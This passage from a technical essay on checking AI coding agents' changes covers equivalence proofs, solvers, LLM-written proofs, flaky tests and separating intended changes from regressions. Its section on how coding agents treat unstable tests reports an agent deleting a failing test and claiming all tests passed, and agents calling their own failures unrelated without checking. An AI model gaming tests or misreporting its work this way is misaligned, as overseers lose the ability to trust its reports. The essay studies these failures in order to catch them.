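Comparing the two versions directly covers only the inputs that somebody tries, which is why the search of ordinary bills missed the refund error. An equivalence proof shows mathematically that two versions agree on every input in the scope. When they don't agree, the attempted proof often produces an input on which they differ.

### Why no tool can always answer

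No procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. Suppose somebody had a tool that could. Take any program P that needs no input and has no outside effects, and run it before splitting the bill:

```python
def split_after_p(total, n):
    run_p()
    return split(total, n)
```

This function returns the same shares as `split` if P finishes, and returns nothing if P runs forever. The tool's answer would therefore show whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

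A tool can still give correct answers for many pairs of versions if it is allowed to answer "unknown" for the rest. Refactorings are good candidates because much of the code stays the same. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) notes that comparing two closely related programs is probably easier in practice than proving a single program correct, and that nobody has to write down what the program should do.

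A small scope also helps, because a computer may be able to try every input. The restaurant's scope allows about two billion calls, which would take a few hours. Since the shares depend only on the inputs, that would prove the two versions return the same shares. But two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, so a proof usually has to cover many inputs at once.

### The bill splitter as a solver query

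Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Let T be the total and N the number of people. The old `split` computes

> b = ⌊T/N⌋ and e = T − bN, then returns e shares of b + 1 and N − e shares of b,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The agent's version computes

The function computes c = int(T/N) and d = T − cN, then returns d shares of c + 1 and N − d shares of c.

If d is between 0 and N, the agent's version returns N shares that add up to T, differ by at most a cent, and put the larger ones first. Only one list fits that description, and the old version returns it too. If d is outside that range, one of the two counts is negative, which Python treats as zero, and the other is greater than N. The list is then too long. The whole comparison therefore comes down to one question:

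> Find whole numbers T and N, with N ≥ 1, such that d < 0 or d > N.

A solver such as Z3 searches for values that make a formula true. It returns some values, proves that none exist, or gives up. The answer here depends on which totals the question allows, and a solver might return other examples than these:

| Totals allowed | Possible answer | Old version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | T = -1, N = 2 | [0, -1] | [0, 0, 0] |
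| 0 or more | T = 10^17 − 1, N = 1 | [10^17 − 1] | [10^17, 10^17] |
| 0 to 2^53 − 1 | No such values exist | Same shares | Same shares |

In the second row, adjacent floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so the division rounds 10^17 − 1 up to 10^17. That makes d equal to -1, and a single diner receives two shares.

The third row needs a proof. Suppose that T doesn't divide evenly and b is at least 1. The exact quotient lies between b and b + 1, and it is at least 1/N below b + 1. Rounding can move it by at most b/2^53. Since bN ≤ T < 2^53, this is less than 1/N, so the rounded quotient stays below b + 1. It can't fall below b either, because floating point can represent b exactly. The agent's version therefore gets c = b. (The cases where b is 0 or T divides evenly are simpler.)

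This proof requires someone to write down that totals are never negative and never reach 2^53 cents. A test suite can rely on the same assumptions without anyone noticing. The restaurant sends refunds through `split` as negative totals, so checking all the inputs it actually uses produces a counterexample instead of a proof.

The person who writes the query also has to describe Python's division correctly. If the formula treated `/` as exact, the solver would find no difference for any non-negative total. The proof would be mathematically valid but wrong about the program.

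### Programs with branches and outside calls

`split` has no branches, so one formula describes each version. When a program reaches an `if`, symbolic execution follows both branches and records the condition that leads to each. This gives a list of paths, each with a condition and an outcome. The solver then looks for an input on which the two versions' outcomes differ.

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 115 small programs that run inside the Linux kernel for tasks such as monitoring the system or filtering network traffic. A language model translated each program from C to Rust. The tool compiled both versions to the same kind of bytecode and compared their return values, stored data and emitted events. It proved 109 translations equivalent and three partly equivalent. The other three were too complex for symbolic execution to produce a result. Loops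 often cause this problem, because each possible number of repetitions creates another path. These programs were relatively favorable cases, since the kernel accepts only programs with a limited running time.

The proofs explicitly assume that every call to a kernel function succeeds and that memory the program hasn't filled contains zeros. One of the original programs, `bashreadline`, sent an 84-byte record without clearing it first. After a short command, the unused part could contain addresses from kernel memory, which help an attacker. The Rust version fills the record with zeros. The two versions count as equivalent under the second assumption, although only the original can leak these addresses. This undetected difference is an improvement, but the first assumption could also hide a regression in how a translation handles a failed call.

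The tool doesn't analyze the kernel functions that a program might call, so the researchers had to write a model of each one. A mistake in a model could lead to a false proof.

### Matching functions and loops

Following every path through a large program is rarely practical. Regression verification, a term that Godlin and Strichman coined, divides the work by pairing each old function with its new counterpart:

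1. Start with pairs of functions that call no others, and prove that each pair agrees.
2. In the functions that call them, replace both members of the pair with the same unknown function, which always returns equal results for equal inputs.
3. Prove that the calling functions agree, and continue up to the start of the program.

Suppose a `receipt` function calls `split`, and a proof has already shown that the old and new `split` agree. The solver can then compare the two versions of `receipt` without examining the division again. It only has to show that both pass the same total and number of people to `split` and do the same thing with the result.

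A proof about loops needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. If the old loop numbers diners from 0 and the new one numbers them from 1, the invariant might be that the new counter is one higher and the two running totals are equal. If the invariant also guarantees equal results when the loops end, the proof covers any number of passes. Finding a suitable invariant is often the hardest step.

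In *Partial Contracts Suffice*, Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose a short description of what callers need from the old function. A verifier checks this description against the old code before relying on it. In one example, a fix changes the height of a box, but the caller reads only its width. The description mentions only the width, so the fix passes.

The approach was tested on 272 pairs of C programs from a benchmark of difficult cases. The verifier alone reached a verdict on 70, and none of the pairs it reported as equivalent were labeled different in the benchmark. Adding descriptions from Claude Opus 4.8 raised the number of verdicts to 105, but 40 of those were false alarms according to the benchmark's labels, a few of which are wrong. About 60% of the pairs still had no verdict. The guarantee also applies only to inputs on which both versions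 finish, so a change that makes a function run forever could pass.

Concurrency makes proofs harder still, because the same input can give different results depending on which thread acts first, and the proof has to compare them all. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) cites research on multi-threaded programs, but the tools described here mainly compare one sequence of operations with another.

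### Checking each compiler run

In 1998 Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation, which checks each result a compiler produces instead of trying to prove the compiler correct. Developers of the LLVM compiler project use the tool Alive2 to check proposed optimizations this way. Alive2 turns the original and optimized functions into a formula, and a solver then searches for an input on which the optimized function does something the original doesn't allow (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*).

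Alive2 checks refinement, which is weaker than equality. The optimized function must give the same result as the original whenever the original's result is well defined. If LLVM's rules leave the original's behavior undefined, as when it divides by zero, the optimized function may do anything. This could be too lenient for an agent's change, because users may depend on what the old program happened to do in such a case.

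Alive2 has three main limits. It repeats each loop only up to a fixed number of times, so it can miss a difference that first appears on a later pass. It checks one size of number at a time, such as 32-bit. And the solver can run out of time, especially on division. Liao and colleagues asked it to prove that `(x // y) * y` is never greater than `x` for unsigned 32-bit numbers. The claim is obviously true and close to the arithmetic in `split`, but Alive2 hadn't proved it after two hours.

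Alive2 proved 20 of 30 valid optimizations without loops within the two-hour limit. It took less than a second for each of 15 of them. The researchers chose the other 15 because Alive2 couldn't settle them in its usual ten seconds, so its success rate in everyday use is probably higher.

### Proving some parts and reviewing the rest

A partial proof can still save work if it shows a reviewer where to look. A tool from UCLouvain does this for COBOL programs. *Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes its use on 3,014 files, about eight million lines, that a company had automatically restructured to make them readable.

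The tool turns each version into a graph of its possible execution paths, labeled with the conditions and database queries on each path. It follows both graphs together and requires each labeled step to have a match in the other graph. A path is complete when the tool returns to a pair of points it has already compared. The tool colors matching parts green, mismatches red and unexplored parts gray. In a more forgiving mode, it can skip up to 20 steps to find the next match, and colors the skipped steps orange for a person to check.

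The tool completely matched 139 files (4.6%) without skipping and 902 (29.9%) with it, but the additional 763 files all contain steps that somebody still has to examine. Some of the mismatches were harmless, such as the one between `A = 0 OR B = 0` and `B = 0 OR A = 0`, which mean the same thing.

An entirely green file may still behave differently, because the tool ignores most ordinary statements. Ignoring them made some sense for the company's project, where only 17 of the 140 refactoring rules changed statements directly. But a similar tool for Python would find a perfect match between the two versions of `split`, since neither has a branch and the error is in an ordinary division. The researchers recommend using the tool to decide which parts to test more thoroughly.

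### Proofs written by language models

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can handle problems that automatic solvers cannot, because somebody writes out the proof step by step and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Writing these proofs used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. Language models can now do much of this work, and nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs.

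Liao and colleagues built a tool that writes the theorem and an outline of the proof, then uses GPT-5.5 to complete the proof. On 148 LLVM optimizations, the tool proved all 74 valid ones correct and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It proved the claim about division in under six minutes. Proofs for the valid optimizations without loops took about 11 minutes on average.

One of the tool's proofs covers an optimization that replaces a loop with a division. The loop counts how many times b can be subtracted from x. The invariant is that the number of subtractions so far plus ⌊x/b⌋, for the current value of x, never changes. If x starts at 100 and b is 3, the sum is 0 + 33, then 1 + 32, and finally 33 + 0, so the loop returns 33, the same as the division. The argument works for any number of passes. However, the tool handles only whole numbers and simple loops, and doesn't yet support memory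 operations.

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, applied the idea to 519 C programs that a model had translated to Rust. Their tool compiles both versions to LLVM's internal language, and an agent writes a Rocq proof that the Rust version refines the C version. The results were:

| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
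| Proved | 486 |
| Real difference found | 3 |
| False alarm | 23 |
| No result | 7 |

One of the real differences arose because the C program stored a text's length in a 32-bit number. For a text of 2^32 + 3 characters, it recorded a length of 3 and processed only the first three. The Rust version tried to process the whole text and crashed. An ordinary test suite is unlikely to include a text of over four billion characters. The other two differences appear only when the computer can't allocate memory, and many teams would accept them. The false alarms came from C programs whose behavior was undefined in C but became defined after compilation.

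Checking a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, though one with a triple-nested loop took over five hours. The programs averaged only 13 lines, and the researchers chose the allowed inputs for each one by hand. The proofs also depend on models of 74 C and Rust library functions.

Both teams forbid the agent from changing the theorem and reject proofs that contain gaps or extra assumptions. Otherwise an agent could pass by proving an easier statement. With `split`, it could do this by leaving refunds out of the theorem.

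For larger programs, it may be more practical to prove that the translation rules are correct than to prove that the translated code matches the original. In *ForTress*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 105,631 lines of scientific software from Fortran to Python using rules that a language model had written. One rule replaced Fortran's rounding function `ANINT` with NumPy's `round`. Both turn 1.5 into 2, but `ANINT` turns 2.5 into 3 and `round` turns it into 2. The model proved the rule wrong, repaired it, and proved the new version correct. Of 188 audits of such rules, 121 ended with a proof of correctness.

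The proof for the repaired rule treats numbers as exact, but the program uses floating point, a gap like the one in the bill splitter's query. The kernel can't check whether a theorem describes the real program. Dai and colleagues therefore have human experts check that the formal descriptions of Fortran and Python are accurate and that each theorem matches its rule.

Language models had already written proofs about other kinds of software. In *ProofWright* (2025), agents write Rocq proofs that AI-written code for graphics processors matches the original program. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, with human guidance, developed a large compiler proof in about 96 hours.

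### Asking a model for a verdict

Asking a language model whether two programs are equivalent and accepting its answer is much easier than proving it. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, compared such answers with checked proofs. They gave five models 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages. The models gave the right verdict 90.6% of the time, but only 56.4% of their first proofs passed an automatic check. With feedback from the checker, 79.7% eventually passed.

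The 90.6% doesn't measure how often a model would accept a regression, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. In a more informative test, the models judged individual claims from their own proofs and accepted 27 of the 411 that a solver had refuted, or 6.6%.

A correct verdict can also rest on a false argument. One pair of programs computed a row of pixels in an image of the Mandelbrot set. The original reset the variables `x` and `y` at the end of each pixel, and the optimized version reset them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but claimed that each variable always had the same value in both programs at the top of the outer loop. In one run, `x` and `y` at that point were 0 and 0 in the original and 5 and 0 in the optimized version. When the researchers required a checkable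 proof, the model found an invariant that handled this case.

Kachroo and colleagues designed their tool, FEAgent, to make a model's verdict more reliable, particularly for code that nobody can run because it needs an obsolete or unavailable system. A language model proposes inputs that might expose a difference. Two other model sessions each receive one version of the program and predict what it will do, without seeing the other version or its predicted output. Fixed rules then combine these predictions with an analysis of the code's structure and return a verdict of equivalent, inequivalent or unclear.

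The researchers tested FEAgent on 1,200 pairs of Python programs from a published benchmark, and its verdict differed from the benchmark's label on 230. They ran the disputed programs and confirmed that the label was wrong in 216 cases. In each of these, programs labeled equivalent gave different outputs for at least one input. The researchers also tested FEAgent on the agent-written bug fixes discussed earlier, and running the code confirmed most of the differences it reported.

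These figures show that most of the differences FEAgent reports are real, but not how often its "equivalent" verdicts are correct, because the researchers didn't audit the pairs on which FEAgent agreed with the benchmark. Someone deciding whether to accept a change most needs to know how often those verdicts are correct, since a wrong one could lead them to accept a change that alters the code's behavior.

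An "equivalent" verdict from FEAgent is a prediction, because it relies on a limited set of inputs and on outputs predicted by a model. If the model tried only ordinary bills on the agent's `split`, or wrongly predicted that `int(-0.5)` gives -1, FEAgent would miss the refund error. When both versions can run, differential testing on the same inputs replaces the predicted outputs with real ones.

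## Handling results that vary from run to run

Even real outputs can differ between two runs of the same code. For example, the restaurant's scope requires every call to `split` to finish within a tenth of a second. A call normally takes far less, but one may occasionally exceed the limit on a busy machine, and the test then fails even though the code is fine. A test that can both pass and fail on the same code is called flaky.

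Flaky tests cause false alarms, and people who see too many may ignore real failures. Some regressions are also intermittent, so a test may miss them in some runs.

### Where the variation comes from

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014) examined 201 commits that appeared to fix flaky tests in 51 Apache projects and identified the cause of the flakiness in 161 of them. The table lists the three most common causes and three others, with examples of how each could arise in the restaurant's software.

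| Cause | Fixes (of 161) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for a slower step | 74 | A test reads the receipt before the program has finished writing it |
| Concurrency | 32 | Two terminals update the same bill at once |
| Test order | 19 | One test leaves a tip in the database, and the next expects none |
| Network | 10 | The card company's server responds late |
| Dates and times | 5 | A test starts just before midnight and ends just after |
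| Randomness | 4 | A randomly generated bill happens to have zero diners |

In this sample, 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the program rather than only the test, and 94% of those changes repaired a bug. More than a fifth of the flaky tests were therefore evidence of a bug in the program. The sample includes only flaky tests that somebody fixed, so it may underrepresent causes that are hard to diagnose.

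Large companies have many flaky tests. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. Google later found that about 63,000 of 4.2 million tests had a flaky run in a single week. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that flaky tests shared between projects affected 55% of 649 projects in OpenStack, a large collection of cloud software, and made reviews take longer.

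Language models write flaky tests too. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had two models from 2024 extend the tests of four database systems, then ran each test 30 times. In SAP HANA, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with 0.29% and 0.39% of the passing tests the two models wrote. In MySQL, one model's tests were flaky less often than the existing tests, and the other's slightly more often. Of the 115 flaky tests the models wrote, 72 depended on the database returning rows in an order it doesn't guarantee.

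The models also copied flakiness from the tests they were shown. When the researchers added a coin flip to the existing tests, so that each failed half the time, the models copied it into about two-thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. Flaky tests are therefore worth repairing before using them as examples for a model.

Evidence about newer agents is weaker. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found calls to random functions or the system clock in 5.2% of test files written by agents and 3.1% of those written by people. These calls are only warning signs that results may vary, since the reported figures come from reading the files without running them.

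### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose a check consists of 1,000 tests, each of which fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails on a harmless change is

> 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If a failure counts only when the test fails again on a second run, each test raises a false alarm once in a million attempts. The check then flags about 0.1% of harmless changes.

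Accepting a test if any of its repeated runs succeeds also lets intermittent regressions through. Suppose an agent's change introduces a fault that makes one test fail in 20% of runs. If one success in three runs is enough, the change passes 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% of the time. If all three runs must succeed, it passes 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time.

| Rule for each test | Harmless changes flagged | Chance that the regression passes |
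|---|---|---|
| One run must pass | 63% | 80% |
| At least one of two runs must pass | 0.1% | 96% |
| At least one of three runs must pass | 0.0001% | 99.2% |
| All three runs must pass | 95% | 51.2% |
| After a first failure, all 20 further runs must pass | 2% | 80% |

The last rule is much better than the usual retry. It removes nearly all the false alarms and lets through hardly any more regressions than a single run, because a test that really fails 20% of the time will almost certainly fail again within 20 runs. But it can't help when the first run happens to pass. Catching this regression 99% of the time would require running the test 21 times from the start, which may be worthwhile for a change to code that depends on timing.

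Google lets developers mark a test as flaky and then reports a failure only if the test fails three times in a row. Micco acknowledges that this encourages people to ignore flakiness. Rerunning the test also delays the report of a real failure, since a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to show that a change has broken something.

Real failures are less independent than this arithmetic assumes. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Hilton (2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests in their data belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. If three-quarters of the 1,000 tests always failed in groups of that size, the check would flag about 26% of harmless changes instead of 63%. But retries would probably work less well than the table suggests, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a network outage, may last into the second run.

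### What each remedy can hide

Retrying leaves the cause of the variation in place. Removing the cause is usually better, although this can also prevent the check from detecting some faults.

A fixed seed makes a program draw the same "random" numbers on every run, and a fake clock gives every run the same time. Both can hide bugs. One flaky test that Luo and colleagues examined failed only when a random one-byte number was exactly 0. With a fixed seed, that test would most likely have passed every time, hiding the failure. A clock stopped at noon can't expose a receipt that shows the wrong date after midnight. Running the tests with several recorded seeds and a few dates likely to cause errors keeps the results repeatable without relying on a single case that happens to pass.

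Isolated environments keep tests from affecting each other, but they can also hide faults that appear only when data is left over from an earlier call. For example, the earlier rewrite of `split` reused a stored list, so it charged the second table the first table's tip. If every test starts with fresh data, only a test that bills two tables in a row can expose that error.

Normalizing the output can make a test give consistent results even when the program's behavior varies. For example, if a bill-splitting program gave the extra cent to different diners on different runs, sorting the shares would hide the difference.

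Quarantining a flaky test stops it from blocking changes. At Google, a tool automatically quarantines tests that become too flaky and files a bug report for the developers. Micco warns that quarantine could easily mask a real fault in the program. A test may also stay quarantined for a long time, since the flaky tests whose history Luo and colleagues could trace took an average of 388 days to fix. A quarantined test should therefore keep running, and a named person should be responsible for repairing or replacing it by a set date.

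### Running the old version twice

A differential test can measure the noise instead of removing it. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that sends each request to three running copies of a service:

- the candidate, which runs the new code
- the primary, which runs the old code
- the secondary, which also runs the old code

Any difference between the primary and the secondary must be noise, because their code is identical. The simplest approach would be to ignore a field whenever those two copies disagree about it. But suppose a response contains a random true-or-false value. The two old copies agree on it half the time, and in half of those cases the candidate differs, so 25% of requests would still give a false alarm. Diffy therefore counts disagreements over many requests. If the candidate and the primary disagree on a field about as often as the two old copies do, Diffy ignores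 the difference. (Twitter's engineers built the tool, and Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* reports that its original author now maintains a version called Opendiffy.)

This comparison can miss a bug in a field that already varies from run to run. For example, the timestamps on receipts from the two old copies might differ by a few milliseconds on every request. If the new code prints the time in the wrong time zone, its timestamps also differ on every request. Both disagreement rates are 100%, so the tool ignores an error of several hours.

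The same thing can happen with a random choice. Suppose the old billing program picks at random which diner pays the extra cent. For 101 cents and two people, it returns [51, 50] half the time and [50, 51] the other half, so two copies of it disagree on 50% of requests. A faulty rewrite that always charges the extra cent to the first diner also disagrees with the old program 50% of the time. With n diners and one extra cent, both rates are 1 − 1/n, so collecting more requests doesn't help distinguish the faulty rewrite from a correct copy by this measure.

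Each noisy field that matters therefore needs its own rule. For example, a test can require the printed time to be within a few seconds of the test's clock and every receipt to have a different number.

### Programs that are random by design

Checking the random choice of diner requires comparing how often each diner is chosen. A fixed seed isn't enough, because a correct rewrite may use the random numbers differently. If the old code picks one diner and the new code shuffles the list of shares, both can be fair and still give different answers for the same seed. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) point out in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* that fixing the seed works only when the two programs are nearly the same.

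Their alternative is to run each version n times and compare the averages. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average results of the new and old versions, and let s² be the sum of their sample variances, which measure how much the results spread out. The test reports a difference if

> |x̄ − ȳ| / (s/√n) > t,

where t is a cutoff that depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept. For a rate of 5% and many runs, t is about 2.

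Suppose the old version charges the extra cent to the first of two diners 50% of the time, and a faulty rewrite does so 60% of the time. The test can compare these proportions as averages if each run is recorded as 1 when the first diner pays the extra cent and 0 otherwise. It has only about a 30% chance of detecting the fault with 100 runs of each version, but over a 99% chance with 1,000 runs of each. A pass therefore means little unless the tester has decided how small a difference the test should detect and has run both versions enough times to detect it.

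Two versions can also behave differently but have the same average. Suppose each of three diners should be equally likely to pay the extra cent. The average list position of the diner chosen is then 2. A rewrite that picks only the first and third diners, equally often, also averages 2. Guderlei and colleagues therefore also compare the average distance from the mean, which is 2/3 for the old version and 1 for the rewrite.

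False alarms accumulate over many comparisons, just as they do over many tests. Checking 20 independent fields, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag 64% of harmless changes, so each comparison needs a stricter cutoff. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests AI agents, whose behavior naturally varies from run to run. To limit the number of runs, it uses a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

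When there is no old version, statistical metamorphic testing can compare related runs of the new one. Suppose Ana is dining with one other person. A tester bills them 1,000 times with Ana listed first and 1,000 times with Ana listed second. Ana should pay the extra cent about equally often in both groups. If the program always charges the first diner, she pays it every time in the first group and never in the second. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the method to neural networks, which start their training with random weights.

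### How coding agents treat unstable tests

Agents can repair some flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair tool built at Uber that fixed 47.6% of the flaky tests whose failures could be reproduced. Developers accepted 51.8% of the fixes, so only about one in four of those tests got a fix that developers accepted.

Two programmers have reported good results using Claude to fix flaky tests. Ayende, in *Putting Claude up against our test suite*, expected Claude to skip the tests or remove their assertions, but it submitted real fixes, including some to the program itself. Warne (2026), in *Lessons Learned from Fixing Flaky Tests with Claude*, doubts that tracking down all the causes would have been worth the effort before language models. These are individual experiences, but they suggest that finding the cause now takes little enough effort to attempt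 more often.

Agents also sometimes delete tests that reveal a problem. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a test it couldn't repair and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. This doesn't seem typical of the changes that teams accept. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects and found that those with agent involvement deleted and modified tests less often than those without. But reviewers may have kept the worst changes out of the sample by rejecting them.

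A more common problem is that agents explain failures away without checking. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents a series of requests to extend the same feature. In 367 cases, an agent finished a request with its own last test failing. The agents called the failure unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of these cases, but they had run the same test on the starting code in only 23. Some of the explanations were probably right, since 45% of the requests that ended with a failing test still passed the researchers' hidden tests for the new behavior. The study covers failures of every kind, but calling a failure flaky is an equally easy excuse and needs the same comparison with the old code.

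According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026), Google's repair agent, FlowAgent, doesn't attempt a fix when the failing test is known to be flaky or was already failing. This prevents pointless edits, but somebody else then has to notice any real regression that shows up in a known flaky test.

### When a person must look

After an unexplained failure, the check should run the same test perhaps 50 times on each version, alternating between them on the same machine. If the new version has a regression that appears in 20% of runs, it would fail about ten times, while the old version would rarely fail. If both versions were equally likely to fail, ten failures would all come from the new version in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons.

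An automated check may dismiss an intermittent failure only if the old version fails about as often as the new one and someone has traced the failure to a cause outside the program, such as an overloaded test machine. Every other unstable result should go to a person, including a known flaky test that has begun to fail more often and a failure that never recurs but has no known cause. An agent's explanation can help with the investigation, but it doesn't count as a traced cause until someone has confirmed it.

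This rule takes more work at first because somebody has to investigate each flaky test. But once they find a harmless cause, the check can dismiss later failures of the same kind without interrupting anyone.

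## Separating intended changes from regressions

Even when repeated runs have ruled out chance, a difference between the old and new versions may be intended. Most code changes aim to alter behavior. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) classed 31.0% of agents' pull requests as bug fixes, 26.8% as new features, and 24.9% as refactoring. Refactoring made up 14.9% of people's pull requests.

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) examined 164 behavioral differences caused by changes to popular Python libraries and judged 139 of them intended. A check that treated every difference as a regression would have misclassified about 85% of them.

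### Three kinds of change

Barr and colleagues give a formula for how each kind of change affects the test oracle. Dᵢ is the oracle for the current version, Dᵢ₊₁ is the oracle for the next version, and ΔD is an oracle for the new behavior.

| Kind of change | Oracle for the next version | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ | Repair a fault in refunds |
| New feature | Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ ΔD | Let `split` add a tip |
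| Changed requirement | Dᵢ₊₁(a) = ΔD(a) if a is in dom(ΔD), otherwise Dᵢ(a) | Charge leftover cents to the last diners |

The symbol ∪ joins the two oracles, and dom(ΔD) is the set of behaviors that ΔD can check. When a requirement changes, the new oracle takes precedence wherever the two could conflict.

The first formula needs care when the oracle is the old program, as it is in a behavior-preservation check. A correction doesn't change what people want from the program, so an oracle that describes what they want is still valid afterward. But the old program contains the bug, so its output is wrong on the inputs the bug affects. On those inputs, the check rejects a correct fix and accepts code that still has the bug.

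Suppose the restaurant decides that the misplaced refund cent is a bug and that all diners should get back what they paid. For a refund of 100 cents among three people, the right answer is now [-34, -33, -33], but the old program returns [-33, -33, -34]. Let B be the set of inputs that the bug affects, which here means every refund that doesn't divide evenly. A usable oracle for the repair is:

> For inputs in B, use the requirement. For all other inputs, use the old program.

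This has the same form as the formula for a changed requirement, and it makes the check stricter than excusing every difference in a bug fix. The repair has failed wherever an output in B hasn't changed, and it has probably broken something if an output outside B has changed.

B is hard to identify because somebody has to work it out from a bug report, which usually describes only an example or two. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi et al., 2026) describes a fix to the video downloader yt-dlp that broke behavior outside B. The program failed on some Patreon posts because they contained dead links to Vimeo videos. The fix tested each link before using it, but the testing function couldn't read the special format of the links it received, so it treated every link as dead, including the working ones. A test of a dead link wouldn't have revealed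 this, but a test of a working link would, because it passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

### Restructuring and new behavior in separate steps

The old program remains a useful standard for longer if restructuring and changes in behavior arrive separately. Suppose the restaurant wants the last diners to pay the leftover cents, and the agent tidies the function at the same time:

```python
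def split(total, n):
    base = int(total / n)
    extra = total - base*n
    return [base]*(n-extra) + [base+1]*extra
```

About 95% of random calls now give a different result from the old version. Half of those differences are the new order the restaurant asked for, and the other half are uneven refunds with too many shares. A reviewer who expects nearly everything to differ could easily approve all the differences.

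If the agent submits the tidying first, the check should find no differences, so it fails on the first uneven refund. After the agent fixes that error, the tidied version becomes the reference for the second step, which changes only the order.

Agents often don't separate refactoring from other changes. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. It recommends telling agents to avoid unrequested cleanup and to put requested cleanup in its own commit or pull request.

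Keeping refactoring separate from issue fixes probably loses little. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) studied agents that restructured code while fixing reported issues. The agents refactored less often than human developers but used a broader and often riskier range of refactorings. Patches with such refactorings were less likely to compile and no more likely to resolve the issue. This is only an association, since harder issues may require more restructuring, but it gives no reason to combine refactoring with fixes.

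If an agent has already submitted a mixed change, another tool can try to separate it. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) presents RucTangle, which uses an agent to group the edits by purpose and arrange them into a series of commits. The program can run after each commit, as differential testing requires. The team doesn't have to trust the tool's labels, because the check will fail if a commit labeled "refactoring" changes an output in the scope for an input that the check tests.

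### Declaring the difference beforehand

When behavior does have to change, somebody can state the expected difference before the agent starts, as a rule that derives the new answer from the old one. If leftover cents must now go to the last people, the new list should be the old one reversed:

```python
assert new_split(total, n) == old_split(total, n)[::-1]
```

A machine can test this rule on every input in the restaurant's scope. Unlike a metamorphic relation, the rule needs the old version of the code. It uses everything in the old output except the order, so it rejects the mixed rewrite above, which splits a refund among three people into four shares. It also rejects unchanged code, which an ordinary differential test would accept.

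A person must still approve the rule, because a rule can be precise and testable without being what the restaurant wants. The rule above reverses refunds as well as bills. The restaurant might instead want to reverse only the bills:

```python
def expected(total, n):
    old = old_split(total, n)
    return old[::-1] if total > 0 else old
```

| Rule | Bill of 100 cents | Refund of 100 cents | Last diner's balance |
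|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything | [33, 33, 34] | [-34, -33, -33] | One cent short |
| Reverse bills only | [33, 33, 34] | [-33, -33, -34] | Even |

Under the second rule, everyone gets back exactly what they paid, so the old refund quirk disappears without any change to refunds. Both rules fit the sentence "leftover cents go to the last people", and an automated check can enforce either one. Only the restaurant can choose between them, and a few worked examples like these make that choice much easier than reading the code would.

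Language models can draft such rules. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le et al., 2026) presents a tool that reads a pull request's description and any linked issues, then writes assertions about the old and new versions of the changed function. Some assertions require the two versions to agree, others require a particular difference, and others describe entirely new behavior.

One pull request to marshmallow, a Python data-validation library, was meant to make it accept file addresses without a host name, such as `file:///var/storage/somefile.zip`. The tool wrote assertions that both versions accept ordinary valid addresses, that both reject invalid ones, and that only the new version accepts these file addresses. All the assertions held, but the tool then tried more cases and found that the new version still rejected addresses beginning with `FILE` in capitals. Comparing the two versions would have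 missed this fault because both reject those addresses.

Le-Cong and colleagues let a model write the rules and review the failures. On 400 pull requests, their tool produced 39 warnings. Seventeen correctly identified faults in the code, seven correctly identified errors in the documentation, and 15 were false alarms. Twelve of the code faults were previously unknown, and the developers confirmed all of them. The tool works only on pull requests that change a single function. A team deciding whether to merge a change would be safer having a person approve the rules first.

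### Letting a model judge each difference

Usually nobody has declared a rule, but the pull request has a title and a description. Pradel built a tool called Testora that uses them to judge differences after the fact. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the change and writes up to 40 short tests, covering ordinary uses and edge cases.
2. The tool runs each test on the old and new versions in separate containers. It drops a test if both versions raise an error or if the difference disappears on a second run.
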